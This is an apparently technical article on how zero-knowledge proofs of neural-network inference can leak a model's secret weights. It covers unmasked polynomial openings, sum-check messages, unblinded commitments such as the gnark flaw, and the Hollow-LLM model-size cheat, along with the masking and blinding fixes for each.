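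The equations of the circuit then become identities between polynomials, which the client can test at a random point u. Two different polynomials of degree at most D agree at no more than D points, so a false identity passes the test with probability at most D/p. If D is a few million and p is near 2²⁵⁴, one random point is enough. The client needs w(u) to run the test, so the provider sends it with a short proof that the value matches the commitment. Cryptographers call this an *opening*.

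Openings make the proof succinct, since the client never reads the whole polynomial. But each one also gives the client an equation:

w(u) = θ₁L₁(u) + θ₂L₂(u) + … + θₙLₙ(u)

The numbers Lᵢ(u) depend only on u and the encoding domain, so the client can compute them. It needs n equations, each at a different point, to determine the n weights.

A small case modulo 17 shows the calculation. Suppose the provider stores three weights, 5, −2 and 2, at the points 0, 4 and 5. The polynomial through these values is w(X) = 5 + 3X + 2X², which the client doesn't know. Three proofs open it at the points 1, 2 and 3, and the client sees w(1) = 10, w(2) = 2 and w(3) = 15. Writing w(X) = a + bX + cX², the client has

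- a + b + c = 10
- a + 2b + 4c = 2
- a + 3b + 9c = 15

Subtracting each equation from the next gives b + 3c = −8, which is 9 modulo 17, and b + 5c = 13. Subtracting again gives 2c = 4, so c = 2, b = 3 and a = 5. The client then evaluates the polynomial at the storage points to get the weights: w(0) = 5, w(4) = 49, which is 15 or −2 modulo 17, and w(5) = 70, which is 2 modulo 17.

### The chosen-instance attack

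Mohnblatt turned this calculation into an attack on an honest prover. The attacker knows the public inputs, chooses new ones based on earlier proofs, and receives a proof for each, but can't watch the prover's code run or read its memory. A client of a model service has the same access. The attacker succeeds if they output the secret witness with more than negligible probability.

In an interactive protocol the attack would be simple, because the client picks the random points and can pick new ones each time. But proofs of inference are usually non-interactive, and the provider computes the points by hashing the statement together with its own earlier messages (the *Fiat–Shamir transform*). If the provider adds no randomness, the same query always produces the same messages, points and proof, so the client learns nothing new by repeating it.

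The attacker therefore needs many different statements that share one witness. Each new statement changes the hash, and therefore the points at which the proof opens the same polynomial. If the polynomial has degree d, d + 1 openings at different points determine it. Some protocols open k neighbouring values at a time, which cuts the number of proofs needed to about (d + 1)/k.

In some systems the provider's first message is a polynomial z that combines the public inputs with the witness, so it changes with every statement. This seems to block the interpolation, but z is the sum of a public part x̂ and a secret part ŵ. The client knows the public inputs, so they can compute x̂(u) and subtract it:

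ŵ(u) = z(u) − x̂(u)

The result is an opening of the secret part alone, and the attack continues as before.

Mohnblatt shows that ordinary applications produce many statements with one witness. His example is a proof that an account holds more than 32 ETH, a cryptocurrency. To stop the owner from spending the money and presenting the old proof again, the application adds a *nonce*, a public number that it accepts only once. Changing the nonce changes the statement but not the witness.

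A model service meets this condition even without a nonce, because clients send many different queries to the same weights. But the witness of an inference proof also includes the execution trace, which changes with the query. The trace doesn't interfere if the weights have their own polynomial, as they naturally do when one published commitment serves every answer. If the weights and trace share a polynomial, the client can't subtract the trace because they don't know it. A nonce, which a service might include to stop the provider from sending an old proof for a repeated query, would remove this obstacle. The client could then repeat one query under many nonces, keeping the whole witness fixed, and recover both the weights and every activation for that query.

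### How many proofs a client needs

The number of openings in a proof depends on the type of commitment. Systems based on elliptic curves usually open each polynomial at one or a few points. Hash-based systems, of which STARKs are the best known, commit with a tree of hashes and need an extra test to check that the committed values are close to a low-degree polynomial. According to Mohnblatt, this test usually adds 20 to 50 openings per proof.

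Suppose the weight polynomial has 2²⁰ coefficients, about a million, and each proof opens it at 30 points. If no points repeat, the client needs 2²⁰/30, or roughly 35,000 proofs. In a hash-based system the points come from a limited table, so some will repeat. If the table has four times as many entries as the polynomial has coefficients, the client needs about 40,000 proofs. One computer can easily interpolate a polynomial of this size.

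Revealing a larger model doesn't necessarily take more proofs. A provider may split the weights across many polynomials of a million coefficients each, and hash-based systems typically open all of them at the same points. The same 35,000 proofs then reveal every polynomial, though each proof is longer. Solberg's estimate that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model fits this pattern. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is about 1.7 million weights per proof, and a Sable proof of 134.8 MiB is large enough to hold them.

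The 2020 attack on raw outputs needed about 30 queries per weight. With 30 openings per proof, a client learns about 30 weights per query, or 900 times as many. The client also gets the exact weights, in their original order and scale, whereas answers alone can determine them only up to symmetries. Depth, low numerical precision and smooth activation functions offer no protection, because the client is solving linear equations about the encoding, not analysing the network. A provider that returns only labels but attaches unblinded proofs can reveal much more about its weights than one that returns full scores without proofs.

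### Sum-check messages

Many proof systems for neural networks use the *sum-check protocol*, which Peng and colleagues describe as often better suited to layered computations. The provider uses it to prove that a long sum has a claimed value, such as the output of a neuron, which is a sum of weights times inputs. In each round of the protocol, the provider sends a short polynomial, the client picks a random number, and the number of terms in the sum halves.

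The one-neuron model from the background section needs only a single round. Its weights are 3 and −2, and the query (5, 4) gives 7. The provider draws a line through the two weights, θ̂(X) = 3 − 5X, which equals 3 at X = 0 and −2 at X = 1. The line through the two inputs is x̂(X) = 5 − X. The provider then sends their product:

g(X) = (3 − 5X)(5 − X) = 15 − 28X + 5X²

The client checks that g(0) + g(1) = 15 − 8 = 7, which matches the claimed sum, and tests the polynomial at a random point. The answer alone gives the client one equation in two unknowns. The polynomial also gives it g(0), which is the first weight times the first input, and g(1), which is the second weight times the second input. The client divides 15 by 5 and −8 by 4 and gets both weights, 3 and −2, after one query.

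When a layer has more weights, the messages combine them, so the client needs more proofs. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the protocol takes ten rounds. In each round the prover sends three coefficients, one of which the client can compute from the previous round, so a proof gives the client about 20 new numbers. If the client knows the layer's inputs, each of these numbers is a linear combination of weights with known coefficients. About 52,000 proofs would determine the layer's million weights if the equations are independent.

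In deeper layers, the inputs are hidden activations, so the messages are sums of products of two unknowns. But once the client knows the first layer's weights, they can compute the second layer's inputs for every query they have already sent, and the second layer's messages become linear equations too. The client continues layer by layer, as in the attacks on ReLU networks, but doesn't have to search for bends. Finite-field arithmetic is exact, so no numerical errors build up, and one collection of proofs is enough for all the layers.

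a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM* (2026) confirms the general problem in a deployed design. The research arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz develops Jolt, a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs. Before 2026, Jolt was not zero-knowledge, and the developers traced this to one cause: its prover sent the sum-check messages in the clear.

### Masking the polynomial

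The standard repair for polynomial openings is to add randomness that changes the polynomial everywhere except where it stores the weights. Let Z(X) = (X − h₁)(X − h₂)…(X − hₙ), which is zero on the whole encoding domain and nowhere else. The provider picks a random polynomial m(X) and commits to

w\*(X) = w(X) + m(X)·Z(X)

Z is zero at each storage point, so w\* still equals the weight there and the circuit's equations still hold. At any other point u, the client sees w(u) plus a random amount.

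Sefranek's *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK* states how much randomness this takes. If m has k random coefficients, then any k openings outside the encoding domain are uniformly random and independent. The k coefficients of a polynomial of degree below k and its values at k points determine each other, so random coefficients give random values m(u₁), …, m(uₖ). Multiplying each value by the non-zero number Z(uᵢ) and adding w(uᵢ) leaves them uniformly random. A simulator that doesn't know the weights can therefore produce the openings by drawing k random numbers.

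If the mask has too few random coefficients, the client can learn about the weights. In the example modulo 17, Z(X) = X(X − 4)(X − 5), so Z(1) = Z(2) = 12. If the provider uses a single random coefficient m, the openings at 1 and 2 are 10 + 12m and 2 + 12m. Each looks random, but subtracting them cancels the mask and gives the client an equation about the weights, w(1) − w(2) = 8. With two random coefficients, the masks at 1 and 2 are independent, and the subtraction reveals nothing.

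PLONK, a widely used proof system, commits to a polynomial by evaluating it at a secret point and hiding the result in an elliptic-curve group. A client with unlimited computing power could recover that result, so Sefranek counts the commitment as one more opening. PLONK therefore uses two random coefficients to mask each polynomial that holds witness values, although the proof openly reveals only one value of each. It uses three for an auxiliary polynomial.

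Masking also makes the polynomial slightly longer. In systems that pad lengths to a power of two, a single extra coefficient can double the length. o1Labs' *A More Efficient Approach to Zero Knowledge for PLONK* describes a different method, in which the provider fills k of the unused padding positions with random values. Any k openings are again uniformly random. The circuit's checks have to skip those positions, since random values would not satisfy them.

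### Why one mask is not enough for a model service

The provider can draw a new mask for the execution trace in every proof, because the trace is new each time. But clients want every answer to match the same published commitment to the weights, so proofs that open that commitment directly all open the same masked polynomial w\*.

The small example again shows what happens. With two random coefficients, w\* has degree 4. The first two openings reveal nothing, but after a third the client can compute

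w\*(1) − 2w\*(2) + 2w\*(3) = w(1) − 2w(2) + 2w(3)

The mask cancels, and the client has a linear equation in the weights. After five openings, the client can interpolate w\* and evaluate it at 0, 4 and 5. In general, a mask with k random coefficients protects k openings over the life of the commitment. Each further opening reveals one equation, and n + k openings reveal all n weights. The theory of such proofs reflects this limit, and *Zero-Knowledge IOPs Approaching Witness Length* (Ron-Zewi and Weiss, 2024) describes a guarantee that covers verifiers who read a bounded number of positions.

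The provider can make the mask large enough for every proof it will issue before committing again, as FlashProve does. A million proofs with 30 openings each need 30 million random coefficients, which is less than 0.1% of a polynomial that holds 32 billion weights. But if the provider splits the weights into polynomials of a million coefficients, each polynomial needs its own 30 million random coefficients, and the masks take up 30 times as much space as the model.

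A provider can avoid this limit by sending a hiding commitment to each opened value w(u) instead of the value itself, and proving that the committed value is correct and passes the client's checks. One suitable type is the *Pedersen commitment*, which represents a number v by the group element gᵛhˢ, where g and h are public and s is random. The provider draws a new s each time, so the masking does not run out. The same weight commitment can then be used for any number of proofs, as long as it is also hiding and the rest of the opening procedure is zero-knowledge.

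Jolt now protects both the sum-check messages and the polynomial openings with a protocol called BlindFold, described in a16z crypto's technical documentation, *Zero Knowledge*. The provider sends Pedersen commitments to the coefficients, and the client derives its random challenges from those commitments. Both sides then write the client's usual checks as a small system of equations whose unknowns are the hidden coefficients. To show that the equations hold, the provider mixes the true solution with a random solution of the same system.

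The sum-check example illustrates the mixing. The hidden coefficients of g are (15, −28, 5), and the client has to check that g(0) + g(1) = 7. For a polynomial a + bX + cX², this sum is 2a + b + c. The provider picks a random polynomial, say (4, 1, −3), whose sum is 6. After the provider has committed to both, a hash supplies a multiplier, say 2. The combined coefficients are

(15, −28, 5) + 2·(4, 1, −3) = (23, −26, −1)

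and their sum is 46 − 26 − 1 = 19, which equals 7 + 2·6 as it should. The client can check this without learning the true coefficients, because many other pairs would have given the same result. A provider that had committed to coefficients with the wrong sum could pass only by guessing the multiplier in advance. Jolt also has to handle checks that multiply unknowns, which requires a correction term. To save space, it sends a short proof about the combined solution instead of the solution itself. a16z crypto reports that the whole change adds about 3 KB to each proof and almost nothing to the proving time.

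The provider can also get around the limit by committing to the same weights with a new mask for every answer. It opens only the new commitment and proves that the new commitment contains the same weights as the published one. Some commitments are additive, so anyone can compute a commitment to the difference between the two masked polynomials. The weights cancel in that difference, so the provider only has to prove that it is zero on the encoding domain, though this proof needs its own masking. Hash-based commitments are not additive, so the provider would have to encode and hash all the weights again for each answer and prove the equality another way.

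The provider can also move the comparison inside the proof. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) computes a hash of the hidden weights in the circuit and makes only the hash public. The weights then become an ordinary part of each proof's witness, with a new mask every time, but each proof also has to cover hashing the entire model. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) found in *Artemis* that checks of this kind had become a dominant source of overhead in zero-knowledge machine learning. Their method works with any additive polynomial commitment. For the image classifier VGG, it reduced the overhead of the check from 11.5x to 1.1x.

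### Which provers are zero-knowledge

A proof system with "zk" in its name may not hide the weights, because many developers use "zk" to mean that proofs are short and quick to check. The confusion is greatest with *zero-knowledge virtual machines* (zkVMs), which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. A provider could use one to prove inference without designing a circuit for the model. a16z crypto states that most zkVMs are not zero-knowledge unless the user adds a computationally intensive step called *wrapping*. The company has a competing product, but Succinct's *Security Model* confirms that individual STARK proofs in its SP1 zkVM are not currently zero-knowledge.

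In wrapping, the provider keeps the leaky proof secret and uses a zero-knowledge system to prove that this proof would pass the client's checks. The client sees only the second, outer proof. SP1 offers two such systems, Groth16 and PLONK, and Succinct describes its implementations of both as zero-knowledge. A provider that uses SP1 must therefore send the wrapped version and never release the inner proofs, even in logs for auditors. Both wrappers rely on a setup ceremony, which is secure as long as at least one participant destroys their secret. If all the participants kept and combined their secrets, they could forge proofs, but this would not reveal the weights. Sefranek's guarantee for PLONK holds even against a client with unlimited computing power, who could work out the setup secret without the participants' help.

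RISC Zero, another zkVM, is harder to classify. RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model* says that the system hides all program inputs and witness data and aims for perfect zero-knowledge. It also says that nobody at the company has written a mathematical proof of this, and it urges caution for applications with critical privacy needs. RISC Zero (2024) had issued a security advisory in July 2024, after research by Ulrich Haböck and Al Kindi indicated that several STARK implementations could not provably claim zero-knowledge. The company knew of no attack and rated the severity as low. For a provider whose main asset is its weights, the lack of a mathematical proof matters more than that rating suggests, because an attack found later could expose the weights.

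RISC Zero's documentation identifies two further leaks. Proofs that have not gone through a second proving stage reveal how long the program ran. Whoever generates a proof also sees all the secret data, so a provider that rents a proving service must trust that service with the weights.

Jolt has had native zero-knowledge since March 2026, according to crypto.jobs' *A16z Crypto Enhances Jolt zkVM with Privacy Features, Questions Industry ZK Standards* (2026). a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* describes a newer version that replaces elliptic-curve cryptography with lattice cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. BlindFold's Pedersen commitments depend on elliptic curves, so the lattice version would need a different hiding commitment to give the same protection.

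Provers designed specifically for inference more often aim to keep weights private, though Sable is an exception. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) presents proofs that convince a user without revealing the model's weights. Wang claims that NanoZK protects both weights and activations. The proof for each part of a layer stays between 3.2 and 3.7 KB whatever the model's width, so its length does not reveal the width either.

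### Cases of missing masks

Dusk Network, a blockchain designed for private transactions, released its own implementation of PLONK without some of the masks. *Dusk Network*, by the security auditing firm Zokyo, explains that anyone could potentially have extracted private inputs from the published proofs. Dusk's own team found the error. The software's *Changelog* dates the first release to April 2020 and the addition of "blinding factors to provide Zero-Knowledge" to June 2022. The masks are a small and simple part of PLONK, and the paper that introduced the system gave little explanation of them.

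That paper also had a subtler gap. It gave only an informal argument that PLONK was zero-knowledge, and Sefranek found the problem while trying to write a simulator. PLONK's prover computes a long polynomial, called the quotient, and splits it into three pieces before committing to them. The original specification did not mask the pieces separately. In a circuit with a single multiplication, one piece is the product of two random numbers that mask the witness. An attacker with two candidate witnesses can calculate what those random numbers would have been for each candidate, then check which pair has the right product.

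The attack requires unlimited computing power, because the attacker has to undo the elliptic-curve hiding. It also only tells two known candidate witnesses apart and does not recover an unknown one. Sefranek leaves open whether the old version is safe against realistic attackers. The repair adds a random term to one piece and subtracts it from the next, which leaves the whole unchanged. PLONK's designers adopted it in June 2022, and Sefranek proved that the corrected system is zero-knowledge, with an error of at most (5n + 2)/p for a circuit of n gates. For a million gates and a 254-bit prime p, the error is below 2⁻²³⁰, which is small enough for any practical number of queries.

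Corrections to a specification can take a long time to reach the software. Dusk added masks for the quotient only in November 2023, according to its changelog. In June 2024, OpenZeppelin (2024) reported the same omission in the prover of Linea, another blockchain project, and rated it high severity. Linea then fixed it.

Ordinary testing does not catch such errors, because an unmasked proof is still valid. Choosing m = 0 satisfies every equation, so the client's software accepts the proof. As a simple check, a provider can prove the same statement twice. If the two proofs are identical, the prover is adding no fresh randomness, and the provider should find out why before releasing any more. Some masks may still be missing even if the proofs differ. The original version of PLONK would have passed this check, since it randomised the witness polynomials and left only the pieces of the quotient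 without their own masks.

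## What commitments, hashes and keys reveal

A provider that masks every proof correctly can still reveal weights through the commitment, the keys for making and checking proofs, and the circuit description that it publishes. Zero-knowledge does not protect these, because the simulator receives them as input.

### Testing a guess against a commitment

If a commitment contains no secret randomness, anyone can test a guess about the weights by computing the guess's commitment and comparing it with the published one. A match means the guess is right, because binding makes it practically impossible to find two sets of weights with the same commitment.

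The test works on a plain hash of the weights. It also works on the unblinded commitments that many elliptic-curve systems use, in which g₁, …, gₙ are public group elements:

c = g₁^θ₁ · g₂^θ₂ · … · gₙ^θₙ

A Pedersen commitment to the same weights has one more factor, with a public element h and a secret random number r:

c = g₁^θ₁ · g₂^θ₂ · … · gₙ^θₙ · h^r

A small example modulo 23 shows how blinding hides a weight. Suppose the only weight is 3, with g = 2 and h = 3. The unblinded commitment is 2³ = 8. A client who tries 0, 1, 2 and 3 gets 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the match at 8 reveals the weight. If the provider blinds the commitment with r = 4, it publishes 2³ · 3⁴ = 648, which is 4 modulo 23. That value also fits a weight of 2 with r = 0 and a weight of 5 with r = 1. Each of the 11 possible weights, from 0 to 10, fits with exactly one r, so the client can't use the commitment to test a guess.

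A provider can stop clients from testing guesses against a hash in the same way, by hashing a long random number together with the weights. The number has to be secret and independent of the weights. If the provider derived it from the weights, a client could derive it from a guess at the weights and test that guess as before.

Answers also let a client test some guesses, for example by running an open-weight model on the same queries and comparing the results. With a commitment, the client can test guesses offline, without sending queries that the provider might notice or limit. A commitment to one layer also lets them test that layer without knowing the rest of the model. The auditing firm zkSecurity therefore advises developers that a private input should not be easy to guess.

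Blinding protects a guessable secret only while enough of the randomness stays hidden. *zkhack 4 hidden in plain sight* solves a puzzle in which the secret was one of 1,000 account addresses. The prover had stored the address in a polynomial, masked the polynomial with two random coefficients, and opened it at two points. For each candidate address, the solver could subtract the unmasked polynomial's values from the two openings and solve for both coefficients. Every candidate fitted the openings, so the solver identified the right one by rebuilding each masked polynomial and comparing its commitment with the prover's.

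### The flaw in gnark

The gnark library, widely used to write circuits and make proofs in the programming language Go, shipped with an unblinded commitment to secret values until 2024. The security firm Zellic found and reported the flaw, and the developers fixed it in version 0.11.0. GitLab's *CVE-2024-45040* (2024) reproduces the technical report.

Circuits often use a random number to compress many checks into one, and a prover who could choose that number could cheat. In gnark's version of the Groth16 proof system, the prover therefore commits to some of the circuit's values and uses a hash of the commitment as the random number. The proof includes the commitment because the client needs it to compute the same hash.

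The prover computed this commitment with the unblinded formula above, and the elements g₁, …, gₙ are part of the proving key. Developers could trigger the problem without requesting a commitment, because gnark's standard range check, which shows that a value fits in a given number of bits, can create one internally.

Zellic gives the example of a proof that 30 is not prime. The prover knows two secret factors, 3 and 10, and the circuit checks that each fits in 8 bits. The proof should not reveal whether the prover used 3 and 10, 2 and 15, or 5 and 6, but Zellic recovered the private values from the range check. Two 8-bit values have only 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations, which a computer can try almost at once, and in this case the public product leaves only six ordered pairs.

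NIST's *CVE-2024-45040 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, notes that enumeration becomes infeasible when there are many committed values or many choices for each. Sixteen 8-bit values have 2¹²⁸ combinations, but a client doesn't have to try them all, because the commitment c is a product. The client can tabulate the products for the first eight values, then look for an entry that gives c when multiplied by a product for the last eight. Each half has 2⁶⁴ possibilities, so the search needs about 2⁶⁴ steps and a table of that size. This is still out of reach for almost any client, but far below the usual security standard. If the prover had committed to the sixteen values separately, 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses would be enough.

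The flaw seems to have come from reusing a design outside its original setting. gnark's code followed a paper in which the committed values had started out as public inputs, so hiding them did not matter and the paper did not discuss it. But gnark's documentation included an example that committed to variables named "Secrets". GitLab lists the flaw's severity as medium, 5.9 out of 10.

The report proposed adding a blinding factor, as in a Pedersen commitment, and cancelling it in another part of the proof so that the client's check still holds. According to NIST, the patch adds a random value to the list of committed values. This also blinds the commitment, because the group element for the random value serves as h. Users of older versions can protect themselves by manually committing to a random value. The flaw did not let anyone prove false statements, and it did not affect gnark's PLONK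 proofs.

### What a client can confirm about a model

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. At 4 bits each, they have about 2 to the power of 67 million possible combinations, which is too many to guess blindly. An unblinded commitment to such a matrix is therefore safe as long as the client has no good idea of what it contains. But clients often have one, because many models build on published ones.

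A layer is easiest to identify when the provider took it unchanged from an open-weight model. Developers who adapt a model often freeze some layers and train the others. If the provider commits to each layer separately without blinding, the client can compute the commitment for every layer of every plausible open model and look for a match. A thousand models with 80 layers each require 80,000 tests. The client also has to match the rounding and the order of the weights, which the public circuit largely determines. A match reveals every weight in that layer. It also helps the client extract the remaining layers from answers, since the known attacks work through a network layer by layer.

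Slightly altered layers are also at risk. Suppose a layer has a million weights and differs from a published layer in two of them, each by one unit up or down. There are about 2 trillion such layers, and a client trying to match a plain hash would have to hash each candidate in full. If the commitment is an unblinded product, the client can instead divide it by the commitment of the published layer. The unchanged weights cancel, leaving a product of two group elements or their inverses. The client tabulates the 2 million single elements and inverses, then finds the pair with about 2 million lookups. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far too many weights for this attack to work, but a client could find a small manual edit this way.

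If a provider commits to a small part of a model separately, a querying party may be able to recover it by trying every possible value. For instance, quantised models multiply each block of low-precision weights by a scale factor. If the provider committed to a single 16-bit scale factor without blinding, the querying party could find it in at most 65,536 guesses.

The same weights always produce the same unblinded commitment, so when a provider updates its model and publishes new commitments for each layer, clients can see which layers haven't changed without guessing any weights. A single commitment to the whole model prevents most of these tests, because a guess then has to be right about every layer. Blinding prevents all of them and adds one extra factor to a Pedersen commitment.

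### NanoZK's chain of hashes

Some systems also publish commitments to the activations, which need the same protection. NanoZK proves each layer separately, so the client must check that one layer's output is the next layer's input. In the main text of the paper, Wang connects the layers with SHA-256 hashes. If hₗ is the list of activations after layer l, the provider publishes

cₗ = H(hₗ)

and neighbouring proofs have to refer to the same hash.

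These hashes contain no secret randomness, so they hide the activations only if the client cannot guess them. A value has k bits of *min-entropy* if the best single guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Wang requires each hₗ to retain ω(log λ) bits given everything the client has seen, which means more than any fixed multiple of log λ as the security parameter λ grows. This condition is too loose to give a provider a concrete target. A value chosen uniformly from a million possibilities has about 20 bits, and a client can try them all.

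Wang adds that the activations have enough min-entropy whenever the prompts do. That helps against an auditor who doesn't know the prompt, but a client attempting extraction wrote the prompt, so all of that client's uncertainty has to come from the secret weights.

The chain also lets a client test layers one at a time, even if the commitment to the weights covers the whole model. Suppose a client knows all but 16 bits of each of two consecutive layers. Testing both layers against a commitment to the whole model takes up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, guesses. With the chain, the client needs at most 65,536 guesses to match the first layer's hash and another 65,536 to match the second's, as long as different weights produce different activations. A client can also run an open-weight model on the same prompt and find the first layer where its hashes differ from the provider's.

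Wang's formal protocol, given in an appendix, avoids the problem. The provider first makes a Pedersen-style commitment Bₗ to the activations, with fresh randomness each time. The chain then hashes this commitment instead of the activations:

cₗ = H(cₗ₋₁, Bₗ, l)

Each Bₗ is a uniformly random point on the curve, whatever the activations are, so the simulator can draw random points and needs no condition on entropy. These points take up about 64 bytes per layer. Implementations of NanoZK should therefore follow the appendix, not the simplified algorithm in the main text.

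NanoZK's commitment to the weights is the top hash in a tree of hashes over the whole model. Wang describes no blinding for it, so a client could check a guess of the full set of weights against it. Wang concludes that extracting a model served with NanoZK is no easier than finding the weights by brute force from this commitment. That conclusion holds only for what the proofs add to the answers, because a client can still try to extract the model from the answers themselves.

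### What EZKL's settings show, and to whom

Zkonduit's *EZKL* is an open-source library that turns a neural network file into a circuit and makes proofs of inference. Users set the visibility of the model's input, output and weights separately. EZKL's documentation page *Visibility* describes four settings for the weights, which differ in what they hide and what they assure the client.

| Setting | Who can read the weights | What the client receives | Are the weights fixed? |
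|---|---|---|---|
| private | the provider | nothing about the weights | no, the provider can change them for every proof |
| fixed | anyone with the proving key or the model file | a commitment inside the verification key | yes, new weights need a new verifier |
| hashed | the provider | a hash of the weights in each proof file | yes, if the client already has the expected hash |
| kzgcommit | the provider | polynomial commitments in each proof file | yes, if the client already has the expected commitments |

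Weights are private by default. This setting protects the provider best but gives the client almost no assurance, because the proof is valid for any weights that produce the answer. A service that promises to use the same model every time needs one of the other three settings.

In the fixed setting, the proving key contains the weights, although general descriptions of proof systems treat both keys as public. A provider that published the proving key, or sent it to an outside proving service, would reveal the weights. Publishing the verification key doesn't let anyone read the weights from it, but EZKL warns of *dictionary attacks*, which test guesses from a list of likely values.

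EZKL gives the same warning about hashed inputs and outputs but not about hashed weights, although the same test works on them because the hash has no secret randomness. The kzgcommit entry has no warning either. KZG, the polynomial commitment it names, usually has no random factor, so a provider with guessable weights should check whether the software adds one before relying on it. The hashed setting is also slower than the fixed one, which EZKL describes as the tradeoff for being able to change the weights without deploying a new verifier.

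The documentation illustrates the settings with a model that has a single weight, c = 3, and computes z = cx + y. It states that when the inputs and outputs are public and the weight is fixed, the verifier sees x, y and z "but not c". The files the verifier receives do not show c, but a verifier who sees x = 2, y = 1 and z = 7 can subtract 1 from 7 and divide by 2 to get 3.

The public information about EZKL's security is inconsistent. Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) records a review in March 2025 that took 11 weeks of effort, but the entry lists no findings. Zkonduit's project page links to a Trail of Bits report on version 21.0.0, yet the *Security* page of EZKL's documentation still states that the software "has not been audited". Even a thorough audit covers only one version and cannot fix a poor choice of setting. *Security* also warns about membership inference, in which an attacker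 uses a model's behaviour to find out whether particular data were in its training set. Zero-knowledge doesn't prevent this, because the attack works on the model's answers.

### What the circuit, proof size and proving time show

A public circuit reveals the model's architecture, rounding rules and lookup tables. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a public circuit, with only the weights kept secret, as the standard arrangement for language models.

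Constants in the circuit can reveal more than the architecture. NanoZK, for example, uses a table from −8 to 8 for the exponential function in softmax. If a provider fits this range to its own model, the client learns a bound on the activations at that point, whereas a range that every provider uses reveals nothing about a particular model.

Scale factors reveal more because they can depend directly on the weights. A common way to round weights to 8 bits is to divide them all by a factor s, chosen so that the largest becomes 127. If s = 0.002 appears in the circuit as a public constant, the client learns that the largest weight in that block has size 127 × 0.002 = 0.254. The provider can instead keep s in the witness, or round it up to a power of two so that it gives only a rough bound.

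Proof size and proving time matter mainly to a provider that also wants to hide the architecture. In Wang's measurements on ordinary processors, proving the attention part of a layer took 0.9 seconds at a width of 16, 22 seconds at 64 and 184 seconds at 256. Anyone who could time the prover could therefore estimate the width. Proof size is a weaker signal, growing only from 5.2 KB at a width of 16 to 5.8 KB at 256. With EZKL, however, Wang found that proofs grew to more than 14 MB at a width of 512.

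Padding can remove this signal, as it does in the other part of a NanoZK layer. The circuit there always has 2¹⁷ rows, and smaller models leave some of them unused, so proving takes about 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768. A provider that pads everything to a fixed maximum does as much proving work for a small model as for the largest one it might have served. NanoZK does not hide depth in this way, and a client can count the layers because it produces one proof for each layer and two more for the ends.

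The prover's running time can also depend on the weights. A prover that computes g₁^θ₁ · … · gₙ^θₙ can skip every weight that is zero, so a short running time may reveal that the model has many zeros. Constant-time software prevents this leak but loses the speedup from skipping zeros.

### The price of hiding the weights

When a provider hides its weights completely, the client learns only that some committed weights produce the answer under the published architecture, not whether those weights use all of that architecture. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues described a way to exploit this, which they call the *Hollow-LLM attack*. A provider advertises a large model, fills most of it with weights that do nothing, and answers queries with a much smaller model. The proofs are valid because the large model with those weights gives exactly the same answers.

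The first construction adds layers that leave their input unchanged. Each part of a transformer layer computes x + F(x), where x is its input. If the provider sets the weights in F to zero, F(x) = 0 and the output is x. A provider with a 12-layer model can add 36 such layers and advertise a 48-layer model.

The second construction adds width by storing several identical copies of the activations side by side. Adding width is harder because transformers repeatedly normalise activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, but copying changes neither value. For example, (1, 3) and (1, 3, 1, 3) both have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so they normalise to (−1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). If the provider also arranges the weights so that the copies never mix, each copy behaves like the small model, and the last layer reads out the original answer.

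The attack does not break soundness, since the proof does not guarantee that the provider did a certain amount of work. Gong and colleagues argue that people widely assume it does, and cite explanations from the hardware company Ledger and the data site CoinGecko that describe such proofs as confirming a model's size.

A provider's gain depends on how often it makes proofs. Gong and colleagues assume that it answers most queries without a proof and makes one only when a client asks for an audit. If every answer comes with a proof, the provider has to prove the large circuit every time. Proving takes so much more computation than serving that running a smaller model would save only a small part of the total. The provider would still have an incentive to exaggerate the model's size and charge accordingly.

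Removing the blinding would let clients catch some of these providers. An unblinded commitment to a matrix of zeros is g₁⁰ · … · gₙ⁰ = 1, which any client would recognise. But a careful cheat could commit to the zeros together with some random weights that have no effect, and the client could no longer guess the contents. Removing the blinding would therefore catch only careless cheats, and it would also let clients test guesses about honest providers' weights.

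Clients can learn more from additional evidence. Gong and colleagues suggest that behavioural checks, comparisons with reference models or measurements of the provider's hardware may detect large exaggerations of a model's size. If quality matters more than size, a client can ask for benchmark results proved against the same commitment, as South and colleagues proposed. A hollow model's score would then depend on the small model inside it, so a client who is satisfied with the score has little reason to care about the number of layers.

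### Hiding that outlasts the cryptography

A client can store commitments and proofs for years and attack them when better methods appear. Wang notes, for example, that NanoZK's proof system is not secure against quantum computers. A provider should therefore work out what it would lose if an algorithm it uses were broken.

A Pedersen commitment would keep the weights secret. In the example modulo 23, the published value 4 fits all 11 possible weights equally well, so nobody can pick out the right one, however much computing power they have. Cryptographers call this *perfect* or *unconditional* hiding. With *computational* hiding, the published value contains the information, but nobody knows how to extract it in a reasonable time.

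Binding is the weaker property of a Pedersen commitment because it relies on the provider not knowing which power of g equals h. Finding that power is called the *discrete logarithm* problem. In the example, h = g⁸, because 2⁸ = 256, which is 3 modulo 23. A provider who works this out can commit to the weight 3 with r = 4 and later claim to have committed to 5 with r = 1. No commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding, because if every weight fits the published value, a provider with enough computing power can find another one that fits.

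A provider worried about its weights is better off with a commitment scheme whose hiding is more secure than its binding. If binding fails, clients can no longer trust new proofs, but they can still rely on proofs they received before anyone could break it, and the service can move to another system. A failure of hiding exposes everything the provider has ever published to attack, and the provider cannot withdraw the copies that others hold.

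An unblinded commitment would protect the weights much less. Someone who could compute discrete logarithms could turn it into a linear equation in the weights, modulo a prime of about 254 bits. One equation reveals little about a layer with millions of weights. But if the commitment covered only sixteen 8-bit values, there would be just 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so almost certainly only one would satisfy the equation, and standard lattice algorithms would find it quickly. The secrecy of a hash blinded with a random number depends on the hash function, but a 256-bit hash can reveal at most 256 bits of information about the weights.

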